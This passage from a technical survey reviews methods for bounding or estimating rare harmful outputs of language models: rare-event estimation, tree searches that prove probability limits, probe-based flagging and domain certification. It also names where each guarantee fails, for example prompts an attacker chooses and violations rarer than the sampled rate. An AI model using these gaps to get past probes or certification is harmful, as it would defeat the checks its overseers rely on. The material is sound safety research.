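Their theorem also requires at least N samples. With ten bins, p = 1% and δ = 5%, the answer is 528.

The method treats the model as a black box, so the measured property could also be a probe's score. With two bins (flagged and unflagged), p = 0.003% and δ = 5%, it takes about 123,000 samples, slightly more than the 3/n rule requires. Mapping the entire activation this way is infeasible, because even two bins for each of 4,096 entries would give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ bins, and the theorem requires at least one sample per bin.

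Cheng and colleagues describe a target that never appears as unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. This claim is too strong, because the theorem does not cover outcomes rarer than p, and an attacker may know a prompt that produces one. Their finding that models are seldom controllable on simple tasks has the same limit, so it offers little reassurance about attackers.

### When violations are too rare to sample

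Showing that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion samples without a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods that use far fewer. Each method had to estimate how often a random prompt would make a given token the model's top choice, and could run the model only 65,536 times. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The activations that produce a given token form a polytope, so the task directly tests methods for estimating how often prompts drive activations into a region.

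Importance sampling makes a rare event common, then corrects for the change. If a trigger word occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester can put it in half the prompts and count each violation in those prompts as two millionths of one. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. Their other main method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of n recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations without a search for bad prompts. The estimate is right only if the two parts are also independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

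Importance sampling performed best, but it fails when nobody can find a bad prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, yet treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that output. This is a good reason to keep working on activation methods. One of them, quadratic logit decomposition, would need a change before it could help with a linear probe, because it splits activations along the shortest route into the flagged region. For a half-space, that route is the direction that determines the score, so the other part has no effect on the score and recombining the parts adds nothing.

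Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found a different ranking. Before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton had adjusted them using the true rates, which would not be known in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

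Parulekar and Liu's method works in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to the target region and makes varied copies of them, and the next stage requires them to be closer still. If one in ten survived each of nine stages, the estimated probability of reaching the region would be 10⁻⁹. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the older quadratic logit decomposition but varied more. The older method did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, which is probably the right way to score a safety claim. The copies also come from a distribution fitted to recorded activations, so they may include activations that no prompt produces, and a poor fit can make the estimate too low.

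### Rare replies to a single prompt

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 replies were sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

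An automated judge labelled the replies, and its mistakes could inflate the second figure. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 replies would by itself produce a hit on about 63% of requests. But the figure for Olmo-3-7B was 18%, which suggests false alarms are rarer than that.

Angell and colleagues estimate such rates by steering the model's activations towards harmful answers, sampling from the steered model and reweighting the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can't be used for the others.

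*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare-event probabilities without building a second model. The method generates many replies side by side, pausing at intervals to group the partial replies by the model's activations. It then copies replies from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor, but single runs are then unreliable. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

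On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the best version's average estimate for one rare toxic ending was 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, against a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The match is partly luck, because the reference comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million. The estimates' spread was also larger than their average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates for three kinds of harmful request were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These harms were more common, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%.

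None of these estimates is a proven limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does prove a limit, but it is a lower limit on the probability of harm. The paper treats the possible replies to one prompt as a tree that branches at each token. A checker labels partial replies, and a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The probabilities of the harmful branches found so far therefore add up to no more than the true probability of harm.

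Activations help find those branches quickly. Nazeri and colleagues subtract the average activation of 64 harmless replies from that of 64 harmful ones, then favour likely branches whose activations point in the resulting direction. A misleading direction would make the search less productive, but the bound would still be sound, so it is sensible to use a probe here even if it isn't fully trusted.

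In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, using a list of three chemical names as the checker. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no violations and put the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%. The search proved it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower limit was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper limit from sampling was 26%, which is what about 12 clean replies would give. Some of the harmful replies began with the token "IAA", which was improbable but consistently among the model's ten most likely choices. The search can prove that a prompt can produce a harmful reply, but a lower limit of zero is not evidence that the prompt is safe.

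### Proving limits on the text

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) searches the same kind of tree but proves both a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a reply obeys a rule. The method works for rules that a program can check and that a reply can't go back to obeying once it has broken them, such as "never use a delete command". The search raises the lower limit when it finds a finished reply that obeys the rule, and reduces the upper limit when it finds a branch that breaks the rule, which it drops at once. If a model starts with a delete command 10% of the time, one run of the model lets the search subtract the whole 10% from the upper limit, whereas repeated sampling would have to find every such reply separately.

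The method was tested on mathematics, leaks of private emails and insecure code. With the same amount of computation, its bounds were 6 to 8 times tighter than those from sampling, and it identified 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases. The bounds are certain but apply only to one prompt and one way of sampling, so changing the randomness setting requires a new search. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extends a related approach to a set of inputs by reporting the share for which a property holds with at least a chosen probability.

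Long replies are the main difficulty, because the search can count a reply as compliant only once the reply is complete. If every step had two equally likely continuations, there would be about a million 20-token replies, and the search would have to finish most of them before it could rule out a high violation rate.

BEAVER could in principle prove a limit on how often replies to one prompt enter the flagged region. The rule "the probe has not fired on any token so far" suits it, because no continuation can repair a violation and a program can check the rule by running the model on the partial reply. This wouldn't work directly for a probe that averages over tokens, because later tokens can bring the average back down.

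### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit that covers attackers too, though they have to change the system to get it. Their aim is to keep a chatbot on its subject, such as medicine. Alongside the main model L, they train a small guide model G only on medical text. The guide never sees the user's prompt x. When L proposes a reply y of N tokens, the system sends it only if

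L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y)

where k sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines to answer. On any one try, the chance of sending y is at most 2^(kN) G(y), because the system never sends a reply whose probability under L is higher. Over T tries the chance is at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

This expression doesn't contain the prompt x, so no prompt can raise the limit. For example, if the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, then with k = 2 and T = 1 the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴.

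That limit is for one exact reply, and there are far too many off-topic replies to list. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this and use the largest limit over a finite test set. For very short replies, we can limit the chance of any off-topic reply. The limits for all off-topic ten-token replies add up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times the chance that the guide writes one of them. The guide takes no prompt, so an attacker can't influence it and the 3/n rule applies. If 300 million samples from the guide contained no such reply, the system's chance of sending one would be at most about 1% on any prompt, with 95% confidence. For 100-token replies, the multiplier is 2²⁰⁰, which is too large for sampling to give a useful limit.

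The tests paired Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide model for medical questions, and Gemma-2-2B with smaller guide models for Shakespeare and computing news. In one set of tests, Emde and colleagues chose k so that the system rejected 10% of legitimate replies, which is more than many companies would accept. The certificate covers only the subject of a reply, not its quality, so dangerous medical advice could pass.

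### Choosing a weaker claim

Random sampling takes little compute and is probably enough if the concern is false alarms on ordinary traffic. Against attackers, only clamping and domain certification give guarantees that cover every prompt, and both work by changing the system.

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs covered | Models tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping, as in Lu and colleagues | the score stays on the chosen side of τ at the clamped layer | all | 32 and 70 billion parameters | later layers can rebuild the concept |
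| Clean random samples | violation rate at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence | prompts from the sampled distribution | works at any size | attackers choose their own prompts |
| Reachable outputs, Cheng and colleagues | the sample includes every outcome with probability at least p, with chosen confidence | prompts from the sampled distribution | language and image generators | misses outcomes rarer than p |
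| Rare-event estimation, as in Wu and Hilton and Angell and colleagues | none, only an estimate | a distribution of prompts, or one prompt | one to four layers for random prompts, up to Phi-4 for replies | can return zero when the risk is real |
| Guided search, Nazeri and colleagues | harm is at least this likely | one prompt | 3 billion parameters up to Phi-4 | cannot show safety |
| BEAVER, Suresh and colleagues | the probability of compliance lies in a proven range | one prompt | several language models | long replies, and rules a program cannot check |
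| Domain certification, Emde and colleagues | a limit on the probability of each off-topic reply | all prompts | 2 and 8 billion parameters | no useful limit on the total for long replies |
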